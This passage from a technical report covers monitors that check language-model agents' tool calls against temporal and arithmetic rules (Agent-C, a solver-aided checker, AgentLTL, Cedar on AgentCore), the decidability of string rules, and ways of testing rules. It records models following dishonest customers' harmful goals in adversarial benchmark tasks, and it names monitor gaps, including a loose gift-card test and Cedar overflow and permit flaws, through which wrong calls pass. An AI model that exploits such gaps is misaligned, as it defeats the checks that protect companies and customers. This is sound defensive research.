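The comparison's times include building the automaton and the graph for each trace. That is fair for a rule used once, but an invoice rule may apply to every run of an agent. Construction took more than 99% of the automaton method's time on the arithmetic rules, and much of that work can be reused.

Reusing an automaton can save time after only a few traces. As a rough example, suppose the automaton method takes 99 units of time for construction and 1 unit per trace, while progression takes 28 units per trace. Progression is faster over three traces (84 units against 102), but the automaton method is faster over four (103 against 112). The numbers will differ from rule to rule, and integer comparisons may need new graphs for new values. Progression could also become faster if it saved solver answers from one trace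 to the next, which Winkler and colleagues suggest as future work.

Preparing in advance therefore makes sense for a small rule that rarely changes and applies to many runs. The company can try to build the automaton and graphs before it deploys the agent. If the construction finishes, each call needs very little work. If it doesn't, the company finds out before the agent has any payments to make, whereas with progression a difficult solver check may not come up until the middle of a run.

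Progression is better for a large rule, a rule needed only once, or a rule whose graph never stops growing. It can also report a separate verdict for each requirement in a long list, so the operator can see which one the agent broke. This is difficult with a single automaton for the whole list. Alamdari and colleagues point out that progression also lets people add or remove rules without rebuilding an automaton.

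For some rules, the choice between the automaton method and progression depends on which is proven to always finish. Both are proven to finish for comparisons over the rationals and for periodicity constraints. For rules with bounded lookback, such as the rule that combines a final invoice with a payment of at least 1,100.00, only the automaton method has such a proof. For the offer rule (o' > o) U (o + s ≥ 500) with rational amounts, only progression has one.

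Running both methods in parallel is a good default for rules without arithmetic if the computer has a spare processor core. Winkler and colleagues didn't build a parallel version for arithmetic rules, but the approach should work for them too, because the two methods give the same verdict whenever both finish. The company would have to limit the time and memory for the construction, since building an endless graph would otherwise take resources from progression for the whole run.

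## Which string rules allow verdicts about every continuation

The rule that x always increases and at some point equals 2 has a counterpart for folders. Suppose an agent searches a disk for old reports. Each folder that it opens must lie inside the previous one, and at some point it must open "/home/ana/reports". If d is the current folder and d' the next, the rule is:

G(inside(d', d)) ∧ F(d = "/home/ana/reports")

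| Folders opened | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| /home | current violation | the agent can still open /home/ana/reports |
| /home, /home/ana/reports | current satisfaction | the next folder could lie elsewhere |
| /home, /home/ana/slides | permanent violation | every later folder would have to lie inside slides |

If a rule compares strings only within a single step, a monitor can find its state whenever the string theory is decidable, as with arithmetic. This rule compares strings from different steps, so decidability alone is not enough.

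An algorithm can decide a single formula that tests how a string begins or ends. In the slides for a talk, *Temporal Logics on Strings with Prefix Relation*, Demri (2015) notes that deciding a formula made of prefix tests is NP-complete, and that the problem still needs only polynomial memory when suffix tests are added. Demri also lists as an open problem whether a temporal rule can repeat both kinds of test from step to step and remain decidable, a question that was not fully answered until October 2026.

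### Automata that store words

Researchers usually study such rules with constraint automata. A constraint automaton has finitely many control states and a fixed number of registers, each holding a word (a string of any length). Every transition has a guard, a condition that compares the registers' old and new contents. One register, d, and two control states are enough for the rule above. The run starts in the state "searching" with "/home" in d.

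| From | To | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| searching | searching | inside(d', d) |
| searching | found | inside(d', d) ∧ d' = "/home/ana/reports" |
| found | found | inside(d', d) |

The violation is permanent if no run can reach "found" from the current state and folder. Deciding whether such a run exists is called the reachability problem. Much of the literature instead covers infinite runs that visit a chosen state infinitely often. An agent's run ends, but a question about finite runs can be turned into one about infinite runs by giving the final state a loop that leaves every register unchanged.

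A guard can compare values only from two neighbouring steps. As Demri and Quaas point out for similar logics over integers, a rule can compare values that are further apart only by passing them along from one step to the next. To keep a confirmed directory, an automaton copies it at every step with the guard p' = p. Each directory needs its own register, so the automaton can keep any fixed number of confirmed directories at a time, but not an unlimited number. A monitor that checks only the past trace has no such limit.

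### Folders as a tree

Kartzow and Weidner (2015), in *Model Checking Constraint LTL over Trees*, let the registers hold nodes of a tree in which every node has infinitely many children. This is a good model of a disk with normalised paths. The root is "/", each possible name is a single step down to a different child, and q lies inside p exactly when p is an ancestor of q.

Guards can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine equality and "inside" tests, and can mention fixed folders. Kartzow and Weidner proved that deciding whether an automaton with such guards has an accepting run is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding satisfiability for the corresponding temporal logic.

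If a company's rules use only equality and containment between a fixed number of folders, a program can always tell whether the rules contradict each other. A monitor can also detect all four states by putting the current folders into the rule as constants. Negation, which was the obstacle for minimum gaps between numbers, is not a problem here because "not inside" is already a permitted guard.

The proof replaces folders with shapes. A shape records which folders lie inside which others, where their paths separate and how they relate to the fixed folders. It omits the number of levels between folders, so a fixed number of registers has only finitely many shapes. Omitting the levels is safe because any run can be changed to leave room for folders that later guards require. For example, if a run uses "/work" and "/work/x" and a later guard requires a folder strictly between them, the run could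 have used "/work/new/x" instead of "/work/x" from the start, which leaves "/work/new" for the guard. Everything under the inserted folder moves down together, so no earlier comparison changes. If the rule names both "/home" and "/home/ana", however, no folder can be inserted between them, just as no integer lies between 1 and 2.

For infinite runs, the algorithm looks for a loop that returns to the same control state and the same shape. Some loops can't repeat forever. For example, an agent that moves to the parent folder at every step keeps the same shape for a while but eventually reaches the root. Kartzow and Weidner call such loops contracting and show that inserting extra folders makes any other loop repeatable.

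Demri and Deters (2016), in *Temporal Logics on Strings with Prefix Relation*, reached the same complexity by representing strings through the lengths of their longest common prefixes. If paths are read name by name, the longest common prefix of "/home/ana/reports" and "/home/ana/slides" has length 2. A path p is a prefix of q exactly when their longest common prefix is as long as p. Every prefix test therefore becomes a comparison between natural numbers, without addition, and such comparisons are decidable even when they repeat.

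The lengths of the shared prefixes also have to be consistent with each other. The path "/home/ben" shares one leading name with "/home/ana/reports", which shares two with "/home/ana/slides", so "/home/ben" must share exactly one with "/home/ana/slides". The translated rule has to include this constraint. A finite alphabet adds another condition, because with only two letters, three words that agree up to some point can't all continue with different letters.

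According to Demri's slides, the size of that last condition grows like n^(k+2) for n strings and k letters. For ten strings, this is about 10⁴ with two letters but about 10¹³⁰ with the 128 ASCII characters. If each letter is a whole name and the number of names is unlimited, the condition isn't needed. Kartzow and Weidner's algorithm also avoids this growth, since it needs only polynomial memory even when the number of letters is part of the input.

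The two logics differ in what else a rule can express. Demri and Deters's logic can compare lengths, so a rule can require each folder to be no deeper than the one before. Kartzow and Weidner's logic can't, but its tree has a left-to-right order, which a rule could use to make an agent work through folders in sequence. Kartzow and Weidner describe a logic with both features as a very challenging goal.

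### A directory and a file extension

In a tree of folders, "q3.txt" is a single step, so a rule that only uses the tree can't refer to the file's extension. A rule about extensions has to treat a path as a string of characters. An extension is then a suffix, and if every directory is stored with a slash at the end, a path is inside a directory when the directory's path is a proper prefix of it.

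Suppose that Ana and the agent narrow down a search together. The folder p can only become more specific, and so can the ending e, which might change from ".gz" to ".tar.gz". Every file q that the agent opens has to match both:

G(p prefix of q ∧ e suffix of q ∧ p prefix of p' ∧ e suffix of e')

The suffix tests alone are no harder than the prefix tests, because reversing every string turns one kind into the other. Combinations of the two are harder because the same string q has to satisfy both, and its two ends can overlap if it is short.

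*Deciding Emptiness for Constraint Automata on Strings* (Peteler and Quaas, 2022) solved the case of one string per step. This problem is NL-complete, so a nondeterministic algorithm can solve it with only logarithmic memory. But Ana's rule has three strings per step. *Reachability and Bounded Emptiness Problems of Constraint Automata* (Michaliszyn, Otop and Wieczorek, 2023) allowed several strings and also the infix relation, "u occurs somewhere in v". It reported that reachability is PSPACE-complete, but part of this claim was wrong, as explained below.

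Michaliszyn (2026) then answered Demri's question in *Undecidability of Reachability for Constraint Automata on Words*, showing that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for temporal logic with prefix, suffix, equality and fixed strings, for any number of strings per step.

### Two words in place of one

Michaliszyn's method represents each string x by two words of equal length, p and s. The word p encodes how x begins, and s encodes how x ends, read backwards. For example, "001" becomes the pair ("001", "100"). The condition "u is a prefix of v" then compares the p-words, and "u is a suffix of v" becomes a prefix test on the s-words. The rule now contains only prefix and length conditions, so the algorithm of Demri and Deters can decide it.

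That algorithm may return pairs that don't come from any string. The pair ("0", "1") asks for a string of length one that begins with 0 and ends with 1. Michaliszyn shows how to repair all such pairs at once by building longer strings. The construction goes through the pairs from shortest to longest. For each p it keeps a left part with which every new string for p must begin, and for each s a right part with which every new string must end. It joins the two parts and then uses the result as the new left and right part. Without fixed strings, the pairs of length one give:

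| Pair | Left part | Right part | New string |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| (0, 1) | 00 | 1 | 001 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 00 | 100 |
| (1, 1) | 100 | 001 | 100001 |

The new strings satisfy every prefix and suffix relation between the pairs, but they can also have extra relations, such as 00 being a prefix of 001. These are harmless because the method first rewrites "u is not a prefix of v" as a positive statement: the strings are equal, or v is a proper prefix of u, or they differ at some position.

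The two words must have equal length because the pairs could otherwise require each of two strings to be shorter than the other. For example, with u = ("0", "00") and v = ("00", "0"), u would be a proper prefix of v and v a proper suffix of u. Fixed strings need a further condition. If p is the fixed string "00" or any piece of it, s must be p backwards, and if s is such a piece backwards, p must be that piece. The construction then leaves those strings unchanged.

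Michaliszyn states the theorem for words made of 0 and 1. File names use more characters, but the construction works the same way for any finite alphabet, and the result of Demri and Deters covers larger alphabets. However, the new strings are longer than the original ones, so the theorem doesn't cover rules that also compare the lengths of the original strings.

### How words can count

The construction can also put one string inside another by accident, which would break a rule such as "v does not contain u". No construction can avoid this problem in general, because Michaliszyn proved that reachability is undecidable for automata with eight registers whose guards use only equality, proper prefix, proper suffix and "neither word contains the other". This holds even without fixed strings or concatenation in the guards.

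The proof makes pairs of words count, so that an automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, the kind of simple computer that made linear arithmetic with lookahead undecidable. In every pair, neither word contains the other. The guard for adding 1 leads from a pair (a, b) to a pair (c, d) under these conditions:

1. c begins with a and ends with b.
2. d ends with a.
3. Neither of the words b and d contains the other.

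Starting from (0, 1), one possible sequence is:

| Value | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 | 00 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0101 |
| 3 | 01000101 | 01000100 |

Each new first word is the old first word followed by the old second word, and each new second word is the old first word written twice. For example, the words 01 and 00 at value 1 become 0100 and 0101 at value 2. The word 0100 begins with 01 and ends with 00, while 0101 ends with 01 and doesn't contain 00.

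The third condition prevents the automaton from skipping values. Without it, the automaton could jump from value 0 straight to value 3, because 01000101 begins with 0 and ends with 1, and 01000100 ends with 0. The third condition blocks this jump because 01000100 contains the old second word, 1.

Several pairs can represent the same value. The pair (0100, 101) also follows (01, 00), so it represents 2 as well. The encoding works because no pair represents two different values. Michaliszyn proved that all routes from one pair to another have the same number of steps, so the distance from the starting pair is a reliable counter, whichever words appear in the run.

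To test for zero, the automaton compares the counter with a stored copy of the starting pair. To subtract 1, it counts up from the starting pair with a separate search pair until that pair is one step below the counter, then makes the search pair the new counter. It has to count up from the start because a pair one step below the counter may not be part of the count. For example, a step leads from (01, 100) to (0100, 0101), but no route leads from (0, 1) to (01, 100). The starting pair, two counters and search pair need two registers each, eight in total.

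An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which is impossible, so reachability is undecidable. This contradicts the 2023 claim by Michaliszyn and colleagues, who reported a PSPACE algorithm for guards that include "neither word contains the other". In March 2026, before the undecidability proof appeared, they identified a mistake in the step that joins constraints together and kept the result only for rules that never negate "contains".

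Michaliszyn credits generative models, chiefly from the GPT-6 family, with proposing important ideas in both new proofs: the counting relation and the function that rebuilds strings from pairs. The models' proofs were much more complicated, and Michaliszyn simplified them.

### Which file rules fall on each side

The undecidable relation, in which one string contains another, is easy to confuse with the decidable one, in which one string begins with another. Suppose two agents share a disk, and neither may ever work in a folder inside the other's. This rule is decidable because it compares only how the paths begin. A rule that neither path may contain the other uses the undecidable relation. The path "/home/ana" contains the string "/ana", even though the folder "/home/ana" isn't inside the folder "/ana".

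Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete for rules that use "contains" but never negate it. A string v contains u exactly when some prefix z of v ends in u, so an automaton can keep z in an extra register. For "/home/ana/q3.txt" and "ana", z is "/home/ana". But finding all four states is undecidable for these rules, as it was for minimum gaps, because it also requires checking the rule's negation, which turns "contains" into "does not contain".

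In Agent-C, rule writers have to build a prefix test out of `contains`. A solver that treats this test as an ordinary `contains` loses the guarantee it would have had for prefixes.

Rules that append text are harder still. For example, a rule might require each backup to have the name of the previous one plus ".bak", or q' = q · ".bak". A string can then serve as a counter, because appending a fixed string adds 1, removing it subtracts 1, and comparing the result with the original name tests for zero. Two such strings are enough to simulate a two-counter machine.

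| Relations that may repeat across steps | Satisfiability | All four states |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and "inside", with fixed folders | decidable | decidable |
| The same, with comparisons of depth | decidable | decidable |
| Equality, prefix and suffix, with fixed strings | decidable | decidable |
| The same, with "contains" but never its negation | decidable | undecidable |
| Equality, prefix, suffix and "neither contains the other" | undecidable | undecidable |
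| Equality and appending a fixed string | undecidable | undecidable |

Some ordinary rules fall between these classes. The rule "No path contains '/private/'" negates "contains" only for a fixed string, whereas the undecidability proof requires the relation between two unknown strings. Neither of Michaliszyn's theorems covers such a rule if it also repeats prefix and suffix tests. The same is true of rules with regular expressions such as `gift_card_[0-9]+`. A fixed ending like ".txt" is covered, but in 2015 Demri listed even the combination of prefixes with general patterns as an open problem.

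### Strings that the monitor already knows

A monitor that only checks the calls made so far can use any of these relations. It can test whether 01000100 contains 1 by reading the string. It can check every step of the counting automaton in the same way, although no algorithm can predict for every such automaton whether it will reach a given state.

For many string rules, the monitor only has to detect violations. If each new report's name must neither contain the previous name nor occur in it, the first bad name breaks the rule permanently, and the monitor detects this immediately. When a rule also sets a goal, such as a file that the agent must eventually write, whether the agent can still reach it can be undecidable. As with arithmetic, the search for a continuation that satisfies the rule may never end.

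A limit on path length helps only if its value is known. With a known limit, such as 4,096 characters, every question about a fixed number of paths is decidable in principle. In the counting sequence above, the words double in length at each step and reach 4,096 characters at value 12. Michaliszyn also proved that, for infinite runs, it remains undecidable whether an accepting run exists in which all words stay below some limit that is not fixed in advance.

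## Enforcing computed rules on language-model agents

To prevent a wrong payment, a program has to check the tool call after the language model proposes it and before the tool runs. A monitor that checks the call after the bank has sent the money can only report the error.

A second language model used as the checker is prone to mistakes on the relations that need computation. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that checks by language models lowered performance by 41%, and attributed this to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). With a symbolic checker instead, agents built on four models broke no constraints in 28,080 episodes.

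### One payment through Agent-C

Suppose that an ordinary program has recorded invoice INV-204 in cents, with a total of 124,000 and a discount of 18,600. The rule requires the payment plus the discount to equal the recorded total. The agent now proposes to pay 100,000, which is 54.00 too little. Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, handles the proposal in six steps:

1. The language model writes the tool's name and then the arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument.
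2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs any state queries that the rules need for this tool. This rule needs none.
3. Agent-C appends the call to the trace, leaving its result open.
4. It translates the rule and the trace into first-order logic, which has "for every position" and "there is a position" in place of temporal operators. The rule becomes "for every position i with a payment, there is an earlier position j where `record_invoice` has the same invoice number and a total equal to the payment plus the discount".
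5. The solver Z3 looks for a complete trace that begins with these calls and makes the formula true.
6. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", the tool runs and Agent-C adds its result to the trace. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes another.

Here the payment and the discount add up to 118,600 instead of 124,000. No later call can change what came before the payment, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the payment is not sent. If the model then proposes a payment of 105,400, the call passes.

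Step 5 tests for permanent violation, so a rule that every approval must lead to a payment doesn't block the approval. When the agent tries to stop, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs Z3 again. An approved but unpaid invoice then counts as a violation.

To have an open-weight model write another call, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name, because it has access to all the model's token probabilities. Commercial providers don't expose all of them, so their models have to process the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with the open model Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for a shop. Going back discarded an average of 18 tokens per model invocation, compared with 257 for prompting again, and the agent completed 42.1% of the tasks, compared with 36.5%. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C records a harmless call, `emit_error`, whose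 message lists possible reasons for the failure.

### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, adding a call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. They also prove that every run that ends normally complies. Both results depend on Z3 being right when it returns "satisfiable". In practice, the state queries must also return accurate information, and no other process may change the tools' state in the meantime. The theorems don't cover runs that end in an error, and they can't show that the formulas match the company's policy.

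The proof also treats the arrival of a tool's result as harmless, because no rule can refer to the result of the current call. But a rule about a later call can refer to it. Suppose that a company has three rules:

- The agent must eventually pay every invoice it reads.
- A payment needs an earlier approval request that returned "approved".
- The agent may request approval only once.

When the agent requests approval, Z3 can find a valid continuation in which the manager approves, so Agent-C allows the call. If the manager says no, no continuation can satisfy all three rules, so Agent-C refuses every further call and the run ends in an error. The theorem about normal endings still holds, since Agent-C checks the whole trace at the end, but the agent is stuck even though it did nothing wrong. Whoever writes the rules can prevent this by letting the agent refer a rejected invoice to a person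 instead of paying it.

### When Z3 has no answer

Agent-C's language includes multiplication of unknown whole numbers, which is enough to make it undecidable. Removing multiplication wouldn't help, because `After` can describe the two-counter machine from the section on arithmetic rules. Let `step` be a tool whose arguments are the instruction number s and the counters x and y, and let A, B and C be the machine's three possible steps:

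```
Exists(step(s, x, y), s == 1 ∧ x == 2 ∧ y == 0)
After(step(s, x, y), s < 3,
      step(s', x', y'), A ∨ B ∨ C)
```

The first rule requires a call with the starting values. The second requires every call before the halting instruction to be followed eventually by a call with the machine's next values. Agent-C considers only finite traces, so some trace satisfies both rules exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide this for every machine. The steps use only comparisons and the addition of 1.

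Kamath and colleagues give Z3 two minutes per check. Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable", so it treats a timeout or "unknown" like a violation. This protects the guarantee, but it can block a correct payment. If the model then changes the amount, it replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. Five attempts that each time out would take ten minutes.

A program can check many rules without a search, by calculating with known values. This works when a rule set joins only `Forall`, `Before` and negated `Seq` predicates with "and" and "or", because such a set is a safety rule. Direct calculation would be more dependable for these rules than Z3, which still receives a formula about all positions and may return "unknown". A search becomes necessary when the rules also require something to happen, through `Exists`, `After` or `Seq`.

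### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who needs the agent's help. They used 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran the experiments three times.

Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share in which it followed the policy and also completed the task. This table gives both for the ordinary tasks, in per cent, first without enforcement and then with Agent-C:

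| Model | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 → 100 | 11.3 → 42.1 | 34.7 → 100 | 12.0 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 → 100 | 17.5 → 52.8 | 30.7 → 100 | 14.7 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

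Kamath and colleagues report in their conference abstract that utility across all 165 ordinary tasks rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

The definition of utility explains part of the increase. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B broke the shop's policy in 62% of its tasks, and none of those tasks could count towards utility, even if the customer got the right result. Agent-C stops the forbidden call and gives the model a chance to do the missing step first. In one case, the agent tried to read an order before identifying the customer. After the refusal, it identified the customer and completed the task.

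Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93% of the ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of the adversarial ones, where the customer is dishonest, and it carried out the customer's harmful goal in 29.4% of those. With Agent-C, every model always followed the policy and never carried out the harmful goal. However, none of the shop's 17 adversarial tasks involves an attempt to send the refund for a delivered order to a stranger's gift card, which the loose `contains` test would allow.

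Agent-C didn't always have the highest utility. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec, which checks calls against simpler triggers and conditions, reached 38.7% utility compared with Agent-C's 35.8%, but AgentSpec's conformance was only 79.3%.

*The Verifier Tax*, which studied the same two domains with GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, found less benefit. Its safety layer intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agent rarely went on to complete the customer's task safely, which requires the model to find a correct call after a wrong one is blocked.

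With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without Agent-C and 480 with it, an increase of 44%. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. Agent-C's extra time went partly to Z3 and partly to the model rewriting rejected calls and carrying out steps it would otherwise have skipped.

### How much of the benchmark needs arithmetic

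These results are mainly evidence about order and equality. Kamath and colleagues print four of their handwritten rules for the shop. The rules check, for example, that the customer owns the order, that the order is still pending and that the customer has confirmed the action. Their only interpreted function is `contains`, which tests one argument against the fixed text "gift_card", so none of the four uses arithmetic or computes a relation between the arguments of two calls.

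The airline's policy requires much more computation. Suppose a silver member books economy seats for three passengers with seven bags and insurance. Each passenger gets two free bags, so the airline charges 50 dollars for the seventh. Insurance costs 30 dollars per passenger, or 90 dollars in total. The correct payment is therefore the fare plus 140 dollars.

Of the 17 adversarial airline tasks, 11 depend on a count, a comparison or a sum:

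| What the customer tries to do | Tasks | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number of passengers | 2 | compare two counts |
| Remove checked bags | 2 | compare two counts |
| Pay the wrong amount | 2 | a sum |
| Use too many cards or certificates | 2 | a count |
| Misstate the number of paid bags | 2 | multiplication and subtraction |
| Cancel too late | 1 | a time difference |

In the adversarial tasks for the shop, the checks need only order and equality, such as whether a gift card belongs to the customer.

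These calculations can appear in an airline rule's formula or in the code of a state query. Either way, the values are known when the agent proposes the call, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well Z3 handles arithmetic on future calls, which is where undecidability matters.

### Checking arguments without temporal operators

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) expresses the policy in SMT-LIB as conditions that must hold before each tool runs, without temporal rules. When the agent proposes a call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in the variables, such as the time of booking or whether the customer has supplied the required information. Z3 then checks whether these values satisfy the policy.

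The framework allows the tool call if Z3 returns "satisfiable" and blocks it if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a small set of conditions that contradict each other. An agent that has proposed a wrong payment would see the amount, the total, the discount and the equation they violate. This feedback is more specific than Agent-C's list of possible reasons. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before the user takes over. Winston and colleagues don't specify what happens when Z3 returns "unknown".

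The test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, with four trials per task. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and GPT-4o helped validate the tool calls.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls, as a share of calls that change the database | about half | 29% |
| Fall in success rate when all four trials must succeed instead of one | 40% | 26% |

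Task success was slightly higher with the checker, but the agent made fewer of the correct calls. The agent was therefore more consistent, although many invalid calls still got through.

A wrong call can pass if the encoding has gaps. An early version of the rules stated that a booking less than 24 hours old permits cancellation, but not that an older booking forbids it, so Z3 could set "cancellation allowed" to true for an older booking. Winston and colleagues found and repaired such gaps by hand after automatic translation proved unreliable.

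Missing values can cause the same problem. Suppose the language model finds the total of 1,240.00 but overlooks the discount, and the agent proposes to pay 1,000.00. Z3 can set the discount to 240.00 and return "satisfiable". The framework lists the variables that each tool's check requires, but this helps only if the language model fills them all in correctly. It is safer to test whether the payment could be wrong given the known facts and allow the call only if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", so that a missing discount blocks the payment.

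The lack of temporal operators affects most of this policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the dialogue or on the result of an earlier lookup. Winston and colleagues can represent these facts as variables, but a language model then has to read them correctly from the conversation. Agent-C takes them from recorded calls instead.

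### Why AgentLTL gives computed arguments little weight

AgentLTL measures how closely an agent follows a procedure, as well as blocking calls. Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint a weight and calculate the score as

1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

The constraints fall into six layers. The sixth layer checks complete arguments, including values the agent must compute from earlier results. It has a low weight because one early mistake can make every later value wrong. The three layers for the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the weight, so an agent that gets these right scores at least about 0.73 even if every amount is wrong.

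This is a sensible choice for training. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward for a small model, and on new kinds of procedure its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. But for a company that pays invoices, a payment of the wrong amount is a serious failure however well the agent followed the other steps.

The cascade arises because the benchmark compares each argument with a value calculated in advance. Suppose an agent should calculate a discount of 186.00 on a total of 1,240.00, but records 168.00 and pays 1,072.00. Both the discount and the payment then differ from the expected values. Checking the recorded numbers against a computed relation such as a = t − d shows that the subtraction is right and the mistake is in the discount. To stop the wrong payment, however, the monitor must also enforce the rule for the discount.

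Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement on twelve kinds of procedure, with between 2 and 50 required calls. They ran each of seven models 360 times in each of three settings:

| Setting | What happens after a violation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | nothing until the end | baseline |
| Block and warn | AgentLTL blocks the call, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged | better compliance for five of the seven models |
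| Soft block | AgentLTL ends the run after three violations of the same constraint | the worst setting for four of the seven models |

The weakest models gained most from warnings, while two strong models did slightly worse. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average. Ending the run was harmful because the agent could no longer recover.

Most interventions concerned arguments copied from the prompt or the order of calls, so the experiment is weak evidence about computed amounts. The setting with warnings is also too permissive for payments, because an agent that repeated a blocked call could still send the wrong amount, although agents rarely did this.

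### Cedar and its temporal extension

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing policies on who may do what. It has no loops, user-defined functions or division, and its integers have 64 bits. These restrictions let a program translate every policy into a decidable theory and determine, for example, whether a new version of a policy permits anything that the old one didn't.

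In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that applies Cedar policies to agents' tool calls. A gateway outside the agent's code checks each call before the tool runs.

Cedar can check `a + d == t` if a single call contains all three amounts in cents. For the directory rule, it can test a normalised path against the pattern `/home/ana/reports/*`. But the pattern must be fixed text in the policy, so it can't use a directory that Ana confirmed a minute ago. If another program lists all the directories above the file, Cedar can test whether that list contains the confirmed one.

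Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error, such as a product too large for 64 bits. Ignoring a `permit` is safe because the policy then allows nothing, but ignoring a `forbid` can let through a call that should be blocked. For example, if a policy forbids a call when 15 times the amount exceeds some limit, an amount of 10¹⁸ cents makes the product overflow, and the policy has no effect. The policy should therefore reject very large amounts before it multiplies.

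A Cedar policy on its own can check only the current request. Since August 2026, AgentCore has also supported rules about earlier calls. These rules are written in Dogwood, a new language that accepts existing Cedar policies. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can match the inputs and outputs of earlier events and relate them to the current request. Rules can also keep a running total.

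AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives an example in which a banking agent may trade at most 60,000 dollars per session. The printed rule has two mistakes. It adds up the costs attached to price lookups instead of trades. It also compares only the earlier total with the limit, although the gateway adds a call to the history only after the call has succeeded. After trades worth 37,000 dollars, another trade for 30,000 would pass, which AWS's own table of expected results forbids. The rule should add up earlier trades and require

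`total + context.input.cost <= 60000`

Even a correct limit can fail because of how the rules combine. AWS writes the budget rule and the rule about recent prices as separate `permit` policies for the same action. In Cedar, one `permit` is enough if no `forbid` applies, so a trade that exceeds the budget could go through if the agent had recently looked up the price. A limit like this belongs in a `forbid` policy, which no `permit` can override.

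The temporal rules look back at most 24 hours, and a new session starts with an empty history. They suit a spending limit for one session but can't add up instalments over two months. To track those instalments, a tool has to store the total paid so far and supply it as a derived field.

### What each design gives up

A company that needs to block wrong payments has to choose which weakness it can accept:

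| Design | If the check has no clear answer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | refuses the call | some legitimate calls, and time |
| Solver-aided framework | not specified | temporal operators, and reliable input from recorded calls |
| AgentLTL with warnings | leaves undecided rules until the end of the run | firm prevention, since a repeated call passes |
| Cedar | ignores a policy that causes an error | earlier calls, division and most string operations |
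| Cedar with temporal rules | denies the call unless a `permit` applies | history beyond 24 hours or from other sessions |

Writing the rules also takes effort, though not necessarily much. For *Soteria* (2026), a system that combines verified planning with enforcement, writing them took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking generated output.

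## Testing a computed rule before it is used

A monitor enforces its rule as written, including any mistakes. Four tests can find many of these mistakes before the agent starts work. The first two use an SMT solver, the third uses a short list of prepared cases, and the fourth uses the real tool.

### Finding a trace that triggers the rule

Many rules for agents are conditional, so a trace satisfies them if the condition never arises. For example, a rule in *Soteria* requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it, and an agent that cancels nothing satisfies the rule. Asking a solver whether any trace satisfies such a rule is therefore not enough to test the rule, because the solver can return a trace with no calls.

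The question has to include the trigger, which for the invoice rule is a payment. Take the three contradictory payment requirements from the first section, but leave out the demand for at least one payment:

G(pay → a = t − d) ∧ G(pay → a ≥ t) ∧ G(pay → d > 0)

A trace without payments satisfies all three. When the author adds F pay, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because a payment can't be both below the total and at least as large as it.

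Agent-C wouldn't reveal this mistake at the start of a run. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the empty trace doesn't comply with a set of rules, no trace does, so a complete contradiction can be detected before the first call. But the empty trace complies with these three requirements, so the agent would start work and Agent-C would then block every payment.

The solver also needs a list of the tools that exist. If the rule refers to `pay` but the tool is called `send_payment`, a solver without this list can include a made-up call to `pay` and return a result that the rule can be triggered. With the list, the result is that nothing can trigger the rule. If a rule contains "or", each alternative needs a separate check, because the whole rule can be satisfiable even when one alternative is impossible.

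### Finding a trace that the author would reject

For the second test, the author describes something that should never happen and asks the solver for a trace in which it happens and the rule still accepts the trace. It helps to describe the outcome instead of repeating the rule's calculation. For the invoice rule, a good choice is "a payment exceeds the total".

Let t and d again be the latest total and discount. The question is whether any trace satisfies

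G(pay → a = t − d) ∧ F(pay ∧ a > t)

One payment is enough, so the solver looks for whole numbers where a = t − d and a > t. Together these give t − d > t, which is true exactly when d is negative. One solution, in cents, is a total of 124,000, a discount of −18,600 and a payment of 142,600. If the invoicing software records discounts as negative amounts, the agent will pay 1,426.00 instead of 1,054.00, and the monitor will approve the payment.

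There are two obvious repairs, and only one of them works:

1. G(pay → (d ≥ 0 → a = t − d))
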